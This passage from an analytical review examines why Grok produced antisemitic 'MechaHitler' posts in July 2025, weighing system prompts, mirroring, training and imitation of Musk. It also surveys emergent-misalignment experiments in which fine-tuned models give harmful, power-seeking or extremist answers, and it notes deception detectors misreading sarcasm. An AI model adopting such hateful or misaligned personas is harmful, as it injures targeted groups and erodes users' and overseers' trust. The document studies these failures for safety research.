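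This result only partly supports xAI's case. It shows that text in a model's context can make it adopt a Nazi persona without any new training. But the biographical facts contained no hateful opinions for the model to mirror, so it must have drawn those opinions from what it had already learned about Hitler, as persona selection predicts.

Grok's own replies provide evidence of mirroring in the ordinary sense. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads on X in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people then read each flagged reply with the posts before it, and found that few were unprompted. In many cases, a user had asked Grok to play a character. One user, for example, asked it to translate condolences for flood victims in the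 voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swearing. In other cases, Grok had picked up the user's own manner. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok. Grok swore too, but correctly explained that heat acts on the proteins in muscle.

Grok therefore copied users' tone in ordinary use over many months, not only during the 16 hours when the restored block was active. The swearing in that example came with no political content, however, and the study provides little evidence about 8 July. Its detector found no threats or attacks on identity, although the collection period included the "MechaHitler" episode. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before the team could collect them. The team had also halved its sampling rate in July while adjusting its software.

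### Objections to xAI's explanation

The historian Angus Johnston called the company's account that Grok was only echoing its users "easily falsified," according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). He pointed to a widely shared thread in which Grok made antisemitic comments although nobody had posted anything bigoted before. Several users then objected without effect.

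xAI's statement doesn't discuss such cases, but it contains the beginnings of a reply. The company blamed mirroring and also the instruction to be engaging, which could produce a shocking remark in a polite thread. The restored block included another relevant line, which xAI did not blame. If any news, backstory or world event was related to a post, Grok was told that it "must mention it". That line would have encouraged Grok to volunteer material nobody had asked for.

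Grok could also draw on posts from outside the thread. CBS News reported that users thought it was taking its information about "Cindy Steinberg" from far-right troll accounts. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts his findings on X, noted that xAI had recently removed lines from the prompt that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. So even if nobody had hidden instructions in a thread, it may not include everything Grok used.

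Grok's response to users' objections is harder for xAI to explain. If Grok had only been adopting the tone of its thread, it should have softened when several people told it that it was wrong. According to CBS News, Grok sometimes admitted its mistake about Steinberg and then made further antisemitic comments in the same conversation. This looks more like a persistent persona than mirroring.

Another objection is that the line about not being afraid to offend people appears nowhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. If the instructions were as old as xAI said, the company may have retired them before it started publishing prompts in May, which would explain their absence. Willison also observed that xAI updated the history by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates. The missing text doesn't prove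 that xAI's account is false, but it means outsiders have to take the company's word for most of it.

The software developer Ian Bicking doubted that any prompt could be to blame. In a comment that Willison quotes, he called the idea "very credulous", because a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison replied that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, this would show that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than its competitors. Mowshowitz was also confident that the published line about political incorrectness would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither Bicking nor Mowshowitz yet knew about the restored block, which was much more provocative. Their point still has some force, because it raises the question of what xAI did, or failed to do, in training that made Grok so easy to push into this behaviour.

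### The surname search

After the episode, posts about Grok began to affect its answers. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, which was by then full of posts and articles about "MechaHitler", and gave that name. Users could then post the answer as a new joke, adding to the posts that later searches might find.

A search tool and a question with no good answer are enough to produce the loop, even without a Nazi persona or training on Nazi material. The loop shows how one day of bad behavior can lead to more after the instructions that caused it are gone, but it doesn't explain where the name first came from.

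xAI responded with more instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes. For questions about its own identity or preferences, Grok was told not to trust third-party sources and to "represent the identity you already know". A version of the Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias, also required it to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier posts by Grok that turned up in its searches. The same prompt still included the original line allowing politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok's public breakdown did not recur when that line returned in mid-July, which supports xAI's decision not to blame it, although xAI had changed several other things by then.

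### Changed training

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that he would try to prevent hateful output in post-training, or with a separate model that detected hate speech, rather than with a line in the system prompt. If a prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He accepted that users can manipulate a chatbot, but didn't think this explained all of the pro-Nazi replies.

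Messing was less persuaded by the idea that posts on X had gradually made Grok antisemitic. Looser moderation may have made the X posts in Grok's training text more hateful over time, but a slow change in the data would not explain why Grok became so antisemitic after one update. A new dataset or a new method of post-training could explain it, because a company can spend weeks training a model and then switch to it in minutes.

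Musk had talked about such changes. In June 2025 he said xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). Rewriting everything would have been a huge job to finish in under three weeks. Fine-tuning on the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk had requested from X users would have been much quicker, but Snoswell notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used them.

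The evidence about the people who rated Grok's answers is firmer. Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had instructed its human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the investigation, xAI also told them that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias. Ratings based on these instructions could move a model to the right politically, although the reported instructions included no request for antisemitism.

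The experts Cooper (2025) consulted for *The American Prospect* agreed that Musk was almost certainly using custom fine-tuning, changes to the prompt, or both to make Grok more right-wing. One of them, the AI researcher Andreas Schou, argued that such efforts were bound to go wrong. Companies train chatbots to be kind and truthful and to avoid bigotry. Schou argued that training one to be "anti-woke" reverses this, and so strengthens everything that English-language text associates with antisocial behaviour, including cruelty, dishonesty and Nazism. His explanation combines the company's aims with the associations that persona selection relies on.

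Schou's argument probably goes too far, because it leaves little room for a chatbot that is conservative and nothing worse. An AI developer who posts as Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought a company could make one with thousands of examples of "tasteful responses to touchy questions". He considered this difficult, but said that relying on a prompt instead would produce a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", which he thought was roughly what Grok had become. On that view, the July episode seems to have resulted from too little careful training rather than from training that worked too well.

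### Imitation of the owner

In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, technology newsletter writer Max Read suggests that Grok was imitating Elon Musk, though he accepts that the prompt and new training data probably both mattered too. Musk had always presented himself as the source of Grok's personality. At its launch, he described it as "based & loves sarcasm" and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way. Text about Grok's likeness to Musk would also have been in the data xAI used to train later versions. Read regards Musk's own posts as antisemitic, and argues that a chatbot that learned to copy him would not have learned where he normally stops.

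Read also thinks irreverence and right-wing politics arrived together because people of Musk's generation tend to associate humour with transgression, and often use "funny" and "politically incorrect" as if they meant the same thing. So when Musk asked for a funny chatbot, he was also asking for a "based" one. If that is right, the link between the tone and the politics came partly from what xAI wanted, and the model did not have to make the connection itself.

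The best evidence of imitation comes from Grok 4. When a user demanded a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that in one such case the search returned 19 posts and 10 web pages, and Grok answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, and noted that Zohran Mamdani's proposed minimum wage of $30 an hour "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok did not mention Musk for most of AFP's questions, though.

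According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, Grok gave a fuller answer with a range of sources when a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. Willison suggested that Grok had information about who built it and who owned the company, and fell back on this when a question assumed that it had opinions. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

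These searches support Read's idea that Grok treated Musk as a model for its own views, but they are weaker evidence about the 8 July posts. Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions as it answered, whereas Read's argument depends on Grok having absorbed his manner in training. xAI also did not announce Grok 4 until the day after the worst posts. Walls suspected that the company had quietly put it on X earlier, because the public account had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. xAI has not confirmed an earlier release. Even a perfect imitation of Musk would not have called itself "MechaHitler" or recommended a second Holocaust, so Read still has to explain why Grok went so much further.

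### The 41-question test

When New York Times reporters tested Grok on 41 political questions, they varied only the system prompts, so the differences they found between dates came from xAI's instructions and not from new training. The test therefore doesn't prove that xAI trained Grok to agree with Musk, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times report that by 11 July, after those instructions, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The reports of the test do not mention any praise for Hitler. This is evidence against Schou's view, since xAI's prompts made Grok more conservative on many subjects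 without making it a Nazi.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If training had given Grok extreme opinions, some of them should have appeared in these answers. But the reporters could test only the models xAI was offering, which may not have included the one that ran the public account on 8 July. They also asked survey questions without including the threads that preceded Grok's worst replies.

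When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). A company can hardly retrain a large model overnight, so a change to the prompt is the most likely explanation. Political aims and system prompts are not really rival causes, because a company can pursue its aims through either the prompt or training.

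### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The speed of the July episode suggests that a prompt caused it. Grok's worst behaviour began within hours of the update and stopped when xAI intervened. But xAI did several things at nearly the same time, including releasing a new model, and any of them could have ended the problem.

Even if deleting the instructions ended the behavior, training may still have contributed. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, then tried to restore it by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. A change to the prompt can therefore partly hide a problem caused by training, at least when the fine-tuning is brief.

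xAI's logs would settle some of the disagreement. They should show which model version wrote each reply and the full text it was given, including search results and any hidden instructions. That would reveal whether the replies Johnston considered unprompted really were, and whether Walls was right about Grok 4. With the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, researchers could go further and run old and new models with old and new instructions on the same threads.

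| Test | Expected result if instructions and posts were responsible | Expected result if training was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| July model, restored block removed, same threads | Hateful replies almost disappear | Hateful replies continue |
| Older model, restored block added, same threads | Hateful replies appear | Few or none appear |
| July model, plain instructions, neutral questions | Ordinary answers | Some extremist answers |

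Neither explanation alone might fit the results. Berczi and colleagues propose that training and prompts both multiply the odds of a persona. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an extremist persona start at 1 to 10,000, and that new training and new instructions each multiply them by 100. Either change alone raises the odds to 1 to 100, and users might rarely notice the persona. Both changes together make the odds even. xAI could then truthfully report that removing the instructions fixed the problem, and Messing would still be right that a change in training had made it possible.

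Researchers would also have to run each combination many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a thread and prompt produced praise for Hitler once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. On X, where many people were trying to provoke Grok at the same time, such a reply would soon have appeared.

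## The view that there is no stable character

Sceptics think there may be no single vile speaker behind a chatbot's series of vile replies, though readers naturally imagine one. On this view, people who call the result a "Nazi persona" are mistaking a loss of control for a personality. Post-training teaches a model to behave well in the situations its developers thought to include, such as requests for help with code or questions about health. An odd instruction, or odd fine-tuning data, can put the model in a situation this training did not cover, where it is less restrained. Its pretraining text contains plenty of abuse, bad advice and fantasies of power, so it produces some of the same.

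### Harmless but unusual training data

If unfamiliar conditions are enough to cause misbehaviour, fine-tuning on strange but harmless data should cause it too. Two informal experiments from 2025 suggested that it does. In one of them, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about taste, in which the assistant always liked unpopular music, architecture or atmospheres. Afterwards, 15.9% of the model's answers to the questions from the original insecure-code study were misaligned.

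In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock trained the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano on 200 answers that were correct but scatological. One answer suggested that a farmer spread manure to improve crop yields. The resulting model usually behaved well, but it sometimes said it wanted to hack into government systems or encouraged users to mix household cleaning products. It gave harmful answers more often than a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

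Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5,000 examples of unpopular taste for one and 200 scatological answers for the other. They collected 150 answers to each of eight standard questions. After the training on taste, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after the scatological training. Another team had measured 4.01% after training on insecure code, so training on unpopular taste seemed to cause about as much misalignment. Comparisons between studies are rough, however, and Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code study, noted in a comment on Bostock's post that fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce 1–2% misaligned answers to these questions.

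A defender of persona selection can reply that strange tastes also suggest a kind of speaker. Woodruff chose these tastes because models already misaligned by training on medical falsehoods, lies or cheating tended to express them. A control model trained on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, was notably less misaligned. One reader of the post suggested a way to separate edginess from oddity. Someone who names an unfashionable band with a smirk wants a reaction, and might well say they would invite Hitler to a dinner party, while someone who names it sheepishly probably just likes the band. If training on sheepish answers caused as much misalignment, edginess would not be the explanation.

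Sceptics can answer that unpopular opinions are also unexpected, and that training on unexpected answers changes a model more. Bostock's model had an initial loss, or prediction error, of about 6 on the scatological answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones. But another reader rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, turning the farmer's manure into "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The initial loss rose to about 7, yet the model became less misaligned. These were single quick runs, but they suggest that the kind of strangeness in the data matters as well as the amount.

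### Lost restraint

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code brings back old behaviour rather than adding anything new. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant built from it, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The ordinary assistant gave a low probability to a reply in which an assistant is offered a wish and wants to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, in a very similar pattern. The ordinary assistant favoured words such as "help" to continue the phrase "I wish I could", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included "control" and "erase".

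Another of Giordani's experiments does not fit this explanation well. It compared Betley and colleagues' insecure code with their version in which users asked for the same code for teaching. The changes that training on each would make to the model were often unrelated or even opposed. If training on bad code simply weakened the model's restraint, the user's stated purpose should matter much less. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* makes a similar argument from an Anthropic study, which found that telling a model that its bad training data is bad can stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

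Returning a model to its pretraining habits doesn't obviously make it misaligned either. In the discussion of Bostock's post, one commenter put some of the standard questions to DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining, by presenting them as records of chatbot conversations. Only one of roughly 30 answers looked like emergent misalignment. The test was casual, but it suggests that misaligned models have moved towards something more specific than their original habits.

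*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn to misbehave on the training task alone, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Persona selection can explain this, because one bad character accounts for all the examples. A loss of restraint can also explain it, if the same restraint covers many subjects.

### Standards of evidence

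Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim about a model: what it does, what effects its behaviour has, and why it behaves that way. A benchmark score can support a claim about what a model does, but to show that a persona caused the behaviour, researchers must intervene on the proposed cause and test other explanations. Gupta and colleagues think researchers can keep using words like "deception" but should define them in measurable terms.

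Gupta and colleagues apply this standard to their own fine-tuning experiments, which they say cannot distinguish between weakened guardrails, damaged abilities and a persona. Their results therefore provide a baseline for judging claims about personas but don't refute those claims.

Their warning about tools that look for deception inside a model applies directly to irreverent chatbots. They tested two published detectors on harmless falsehoods from Llama 3.3 70B, which completed sentences sarcastically, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's line. Both detectors classed at least 87% of these answers as deceptive, so anyone using such a detector to monitor a sarcastic chatbot would often mistake its jokes for deception.

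Steering is the best reply to this view because it changes a feature directly and shows the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthening a single feature made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of answers. Wang and colleagues also found that different features cause different kinds of harm. A general loss of restraint explains neither this finding nor the strong effects of single features. But a feature that causes sneering or reckless advice may still represent only a writing habit. Steering is better evidence of a character when it changes the model's voice, opinions and description of itself together.

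### Models that call themselves aligned

A model's harmful behavior and its description of itself do not always change together. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous advice, ten times each, and had another model score every answer for harm from 1 to 5. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it more closely resembled.

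| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one answer scored above 3 | Trials in which the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Legal | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent-persona" models and the others "inverted-persona" models. The same division appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answers 14% of the time and its harmless ones 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split when choosing between the two descriptions.

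A defender of the view that models have a stable character can reply that characters misdescribe themselves. A fraudster who gives ruinous advice will still claim to be honest, and a model that has learned to write as a fraudster should do the same. Weckauff and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that some datasets strengthen harmful traits but not the traits that govern self-description. In their preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, so one could change without the other.

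Either reply weakens other evidence for personas. If a bad character may call itself good or bad, a model's description of itself is weak evidence about whether it has a character at all. This applies to the reasoning models that named an "edgy persona" while giving bad answers. Persona selection also did not predict which datasets would produce which kind of model, and Weckauff and colleagues do not know what distinguishes them.

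### Damage to the whole cast

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. Costa and Vicente call this "persona-model collapse" in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. They compared the original versions of four models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

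Training on insecure code made the characters more extreme. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the 0-to-5 scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The characters also became less consistent. GPT-4o's answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model. In those combinations, the same character both strongly agreed and strongly disagreed with a statement, so it was hardly a stable character.

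The evidence that the characters became less distinct is weaker. The average answers of different characters moved further apart, because so many went to the extremes. The loss of distinctness appeared inside Qwen3-235B, in the number of independent directions that separate one character from another. In the final layer, this number fell 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than in the secure-code version. Across all 94 layers, the average difference between the two fine-tuned versions was only about half a point.

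Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and persona selection can happen together. A model could become worse at playing tour guides while its default assistant becomes more villainous. As a test, they propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its original answers for the 100 characters. If the assistant still turned bad, that would show that a persona can change without collapse.

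*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared 104 combinations of model and harmful dataset and found little evidence that they all produce the same villainous character. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour, most often deception. This is compatible with persona selection, because different data may select different characters. Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment, which is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning weakens a model's restraint.

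### Instructions and fine-tuning

All these experiments changed the model itself, which xAI says did not happen to Grok in July 2025. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the effects of fine-tuning with those of a prompt. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of several hundred user questions was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers could therefore predict, before fine-tuning a model, which questions were likely to get harmful answers.

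Format also affected the misalignment rate, which fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice. They turned one answer about music into a function that returned the sentence "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos."

Li and colleagues then told ordinary models to be evil. These models gave more harmful answers on average than models trained on insecure code, but distance from the code no longer consistently predicted the harm. The correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

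That conclusion weakens the case for applying fine-tuning studies to Grok, including the work on the toxic persona feature. It counts less against the idea that a prompt can select a character, since a model playing an evil character should be evil about most subjects and need not be worst on questions that resemble insecure code. But "be irreverent" describes only a manner, not a character's morals as "be evil" does, so the comparison does not show what a request for irreverence does.

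### Drift

A prompt can also move a model away from its usual character without giving it another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Reviewers and consultants were close to it, while bards and ghosts were far from it. In Qwen 3 32B, pirates were among the characters least like the assistant.

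The team repeated the work with 240 traits. In Llama 3.3 70B, the five traits least like the assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. "Irreverent" and "flippant" were also in the bottom five for Qwen, though not for Gemma 2 27B. A developer who asks for an irreverent assistant may therefore be asking for nearly the opposite of what post-training produced.

Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to take on other identities when steered away from their assistant character. Steering them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which is not a political ideology. Models also drifted from the assistant character in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own nature, but stayed close to it when helping with coding. The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to this character.

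Applied to Grok, this would mean that the instruction to be "based" loosened the model's tie to its default character, and the posts in each thread then determined which character it took on. Lu and colleagues do not deny that models have characters, and they found the same main axis in a model that had only been pretrained. Drift is therefore a less sweeping form of scepticism, in which characters exist but irreverence does not select a particular one.

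### Predictions for irreverent prompts

If irreverence only loosens restraint, a chatbot's politics should depend on the conversation. The same instruction should produce praise of Hitler among neo-Nazis, praise of Stalin among his admirers, and mostly insults or reckless advice in a thread about cooking. Its opinions should also be inconsistent, so it might attack Jews in one answer and call for a communist revolution in the next. An instruction that is just as far from the assistant's usual manner but not edgy, such as one to be dreamy and poetic, should also loosen its restraint.

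Persona selection predicts a more consistent pattern. An irreverent chatbot that has taken on a far-right character should lean far right on immigration, women and history, even when nobody in the thread has raised those subjects or shown any bigotry. A chatbot with a dreamy persona should have different faults.

The fine-tuning evidence on ideology is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes models that expressed sympathy for Nazism and for other extreme ideologies, a less uniform result than a single far-right persona would produce. Grok's best-known posts of 8 July 2025 were more consistent, even in the thread where Johnston found no earlier bigotry. This consistency favours a stable character, but the surviving posts are not a fair sample, and many of the threads came from the far right.

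The "vulgar" posts of March 2026 are more consistent with drift, since Grok insulted whichever group a user named and did not obviously favor any group. But users chose the targets, so the posts do not show whom Grok would have attacked if left to choose.

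## Does a tone bring a politics with it

Grok's instructions in July 2025 asked for a particular tone along with several other things, so we can't tell from its posts what the tone did by itself. To find out, researchers would have to change only a model's tone, keep its facts the same, and see whether its opinions change and in which direction. If irreverence made models more extreme in every political direction, that would be a safety problem, but it would not explain why Grok sounded like /pol/ in particular.

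Several experiments come close to this test, mostly by fine-tuning models on rewritten text.

### Swearing with the facts unchanged

LessWrong user megasilverfist tested crude language in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025). The models megasilverfist tried would not swear unless told to directly, even when asked to imitate a drill sergeant. So swearing breaks a norm of their training, though it isn't immoral in itself.

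In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ordinary encyclopedic answers about topics taken at random from Wikipedia article titles, and another model rewrote each answer with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then compared each rewrite with its original and rejected any that insulted the reader, demeaned a culture or ethnic group, or added speculation. About 2,000 rewrites passed both reviews and were kept. megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the answers with swearing and another on the ordinary answers, then asked each copy the questions from Betley and colleagues' insecure-code study.

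An automatic grader scored the replies, and megasilverfist read the 75 that it rated worst. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and another two were selfish but not malicious. One of the nastier replies came when the model was offered a wish and demanded help tracking down a woman who had left. In a more typical reply, it wished for the FBI's file on the rock band The Doors. It also insulted a bored user, then offered to help. megasilverfist concluded that all 75 replies suited "the type of person who swears a lot", who was rude but mostly harmless. The model trained on ordinary answers gave no malicious replies.

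The model's politics differed from those of /pol/. When it described how it would rule the world, it often proposed far-left policies, including a global minimum wage, extreme wealth redistribution and a ban on fossil fuels with few exceptions. It presented them as good for people, much as a sincere far-left activist might.

This is evidence against the claim that irreverence by itself leads to the far right. Training made the model crude and less polite, yet the political opinions that stood out were left-wing. This does not show that swearing makes models left-wing, because language models already tend to lean left and the training may simply have made this one express those leanings more bluntly. megasilverfist also did not count the political answers or compare them with those of the model trained on ordinary text.

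The experiment was also small. It used one model with 8 billion parameters. One person judged the replies, and family members checked ten of the judgements. The filter removed contempt for readers and for ethnic groups, which is central to the ironic extremist register, so the results apply more to friendly swearing than to sneering.

megasilverfist also reports that models told to swear can show misalignment without any fine-tuning, but gives no figures. In a list of planned experiments, megasilverfist (2025), in *megasilverfist's Shortform*, raises the possibility that the swear words themselves do the work, by making different words likely to follow. To test this, an ordinary model could continue the profane model's answers from the first swear word. If its continuations were equally bad, there would be less reason to think that training had changed the model's character.

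### Graders and bad language

Part of the problem was the automatic grader, which at first penalised swearing even in harmless answers. When the model offered a bored user a profane but enthusiastic description of the Svalbard seed vault, the grader gave it 10 out of 100. megasilverfist switched to another grader, told it to ignore profanity, and tested it on 500 answers from the training material. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Of the 75 replies that the new grader rated worst, megasilverfist judged 63 to be neither malicious nor selfish.

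This kind of error can greatly inflate a misalignment rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a model's answers are harmful whether or not it swears, and that the grader also flags one in ten harmless answers that contain swearing. If the model swears in every answer, its measured rate is

5% + (0.1 × 95%) = 14.5%

which is nearly three times the true figure. Using the same grader on a polite model does not correct the error, because the polite model doesn't swear. A study could therefore seem to show that a crude tone causes misalignment when its grader was mostly detecting the tone.

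### The same facts in a different voice

Tone can still affect what a model endorses. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety. One version of the answers was scientifically accurate and plainly written. Another kept the same content but used the voice of "a polished wellness publication" and described food as pure or compromised. A third contained pseudoscience.

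The wellness voice made the model more credulous about subjects far from food. On health questions, its credulity score rose by 0.49 from a baseline of 0.10, compared with 0.88 after training on pseudoscience. The plain version had no such effect. However, the wellness-voice model's score also rose by 0.27 on control questions, so the language model that did the scoring may have been reacting partly to the voice.

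Graham and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a separate measure, which scored how firmly the models pushed back on prompts in which users expressed dangerous delusions. The score fell from 0.74 for the original model to 0.58 after training on accurate answers in the wellness voice. When one user blamed a 5G phone tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the retrained one called the user's wish to take "decisive action" understandable.

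The political experiments in the same study show that a model can acquire extreme opinions without an irreverent tone. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers that favoured free markets and low public spending, all in dry academic prose. They then asked the model open questions about what it thought of various groups. It expressed extreme views in 28% of its answers, while the original model never did. The figure was 51% after training on 100 answers about music from the point of view of a conservative, working-class country fan.

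When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style without changing their content, the model's opinions shifted in similar directions but less far. The direction in that experiment therefore came from the content, though the tone affected the size of the shift.

Some voices bring a mix of political opinions. A model trained to talk about music like a snobbish professor moved right on race and transgender people but left on the environment. Other cultural signals bring no clear politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to support teams from either the coastal or the southern United States. The researchers predicted that each model would adopt the politics of its region. Both changed many of their political answers, but they behaved similarly, and neither became clearly liberal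 or conservative. An association that seems obvious to people may have little influence on a model.

These results come from fine-tuning, and prompts seem to have weaker effects. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects it produced much less, especially with the right-leaning examples. They also told the model to be, for instance, an economist who emphasises market efficiency, which changed its tone strongly but its ideology less coherently. This is evidence against the idea that a few words about attitude were enough to give Grok a whole ideology, unless xAI's training had already made that ideology easy to elicit.

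### Learning to talk like Reddit

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or abusive post, and a model writing it ought to be civil. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) accidentally made such a model abusive in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They had versions of LLaMA2-13B reply to 128 toxic comments from political sections of Reddit, and counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Google's Perspective tool.

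The original model wrote no toxic replies. After fine-tuning on 500 examples of hate speech paired with counterspeech, it wrote one (0.8%). The researchers then trained another version on the same examples and about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from five political sections of Reddit, hoping it would fit in better. That version wrote 17 toxic replies (13.3%).

Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. Across the study, models without fine-tuning wrote replies averaging 73 tokens and openly appealed to standards of behaviour in nearly all of them. Fine-tuned models averaged 17 tokens and did so in only a fifth of their replies. Only the models trained on Reddit exchanges moved closer in style to the toxic comments they were answering. About 19% of those exchanges were above the toxicity threshold, so these models had learned to join the argument instead of moderating it.

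The hostile conversation alone did not have this effect. Cima and colleagues also gave the original model the preceding posts and ten earlier comments by the person it was answering, and it still wrote no toxic replies. Evidently, a model can read abuse and stay civil when instructed to. Grok's restored instructions, by contrast, were to reflect the tone of the post.

The study provides little evidence about political direction. The Reddit sections included both left-wing and right-wing communities, and Perspective measures rudeness, not ideology. The model was also trained on the manner and the hostility together, so the result cannot show whether one would have produced the other.

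### Personas with a stated politics

Other researchers start with the politics instead of the tone. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. The test scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

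Most answers were left-libertarian, whichever persona the model was playing. Adding "right-authoritarian" to the persona descriptions shifted every model's answers in that direction. Llama-3.1-70B's answers shifted 4.7 points to the right economically and 7.2 points towards authoritarianism. Adding "left-libertarian" shifted them only 1.0 points to the left and 1.9 points towards libertarianism, perhaps partly because they had less room to move in that direction.

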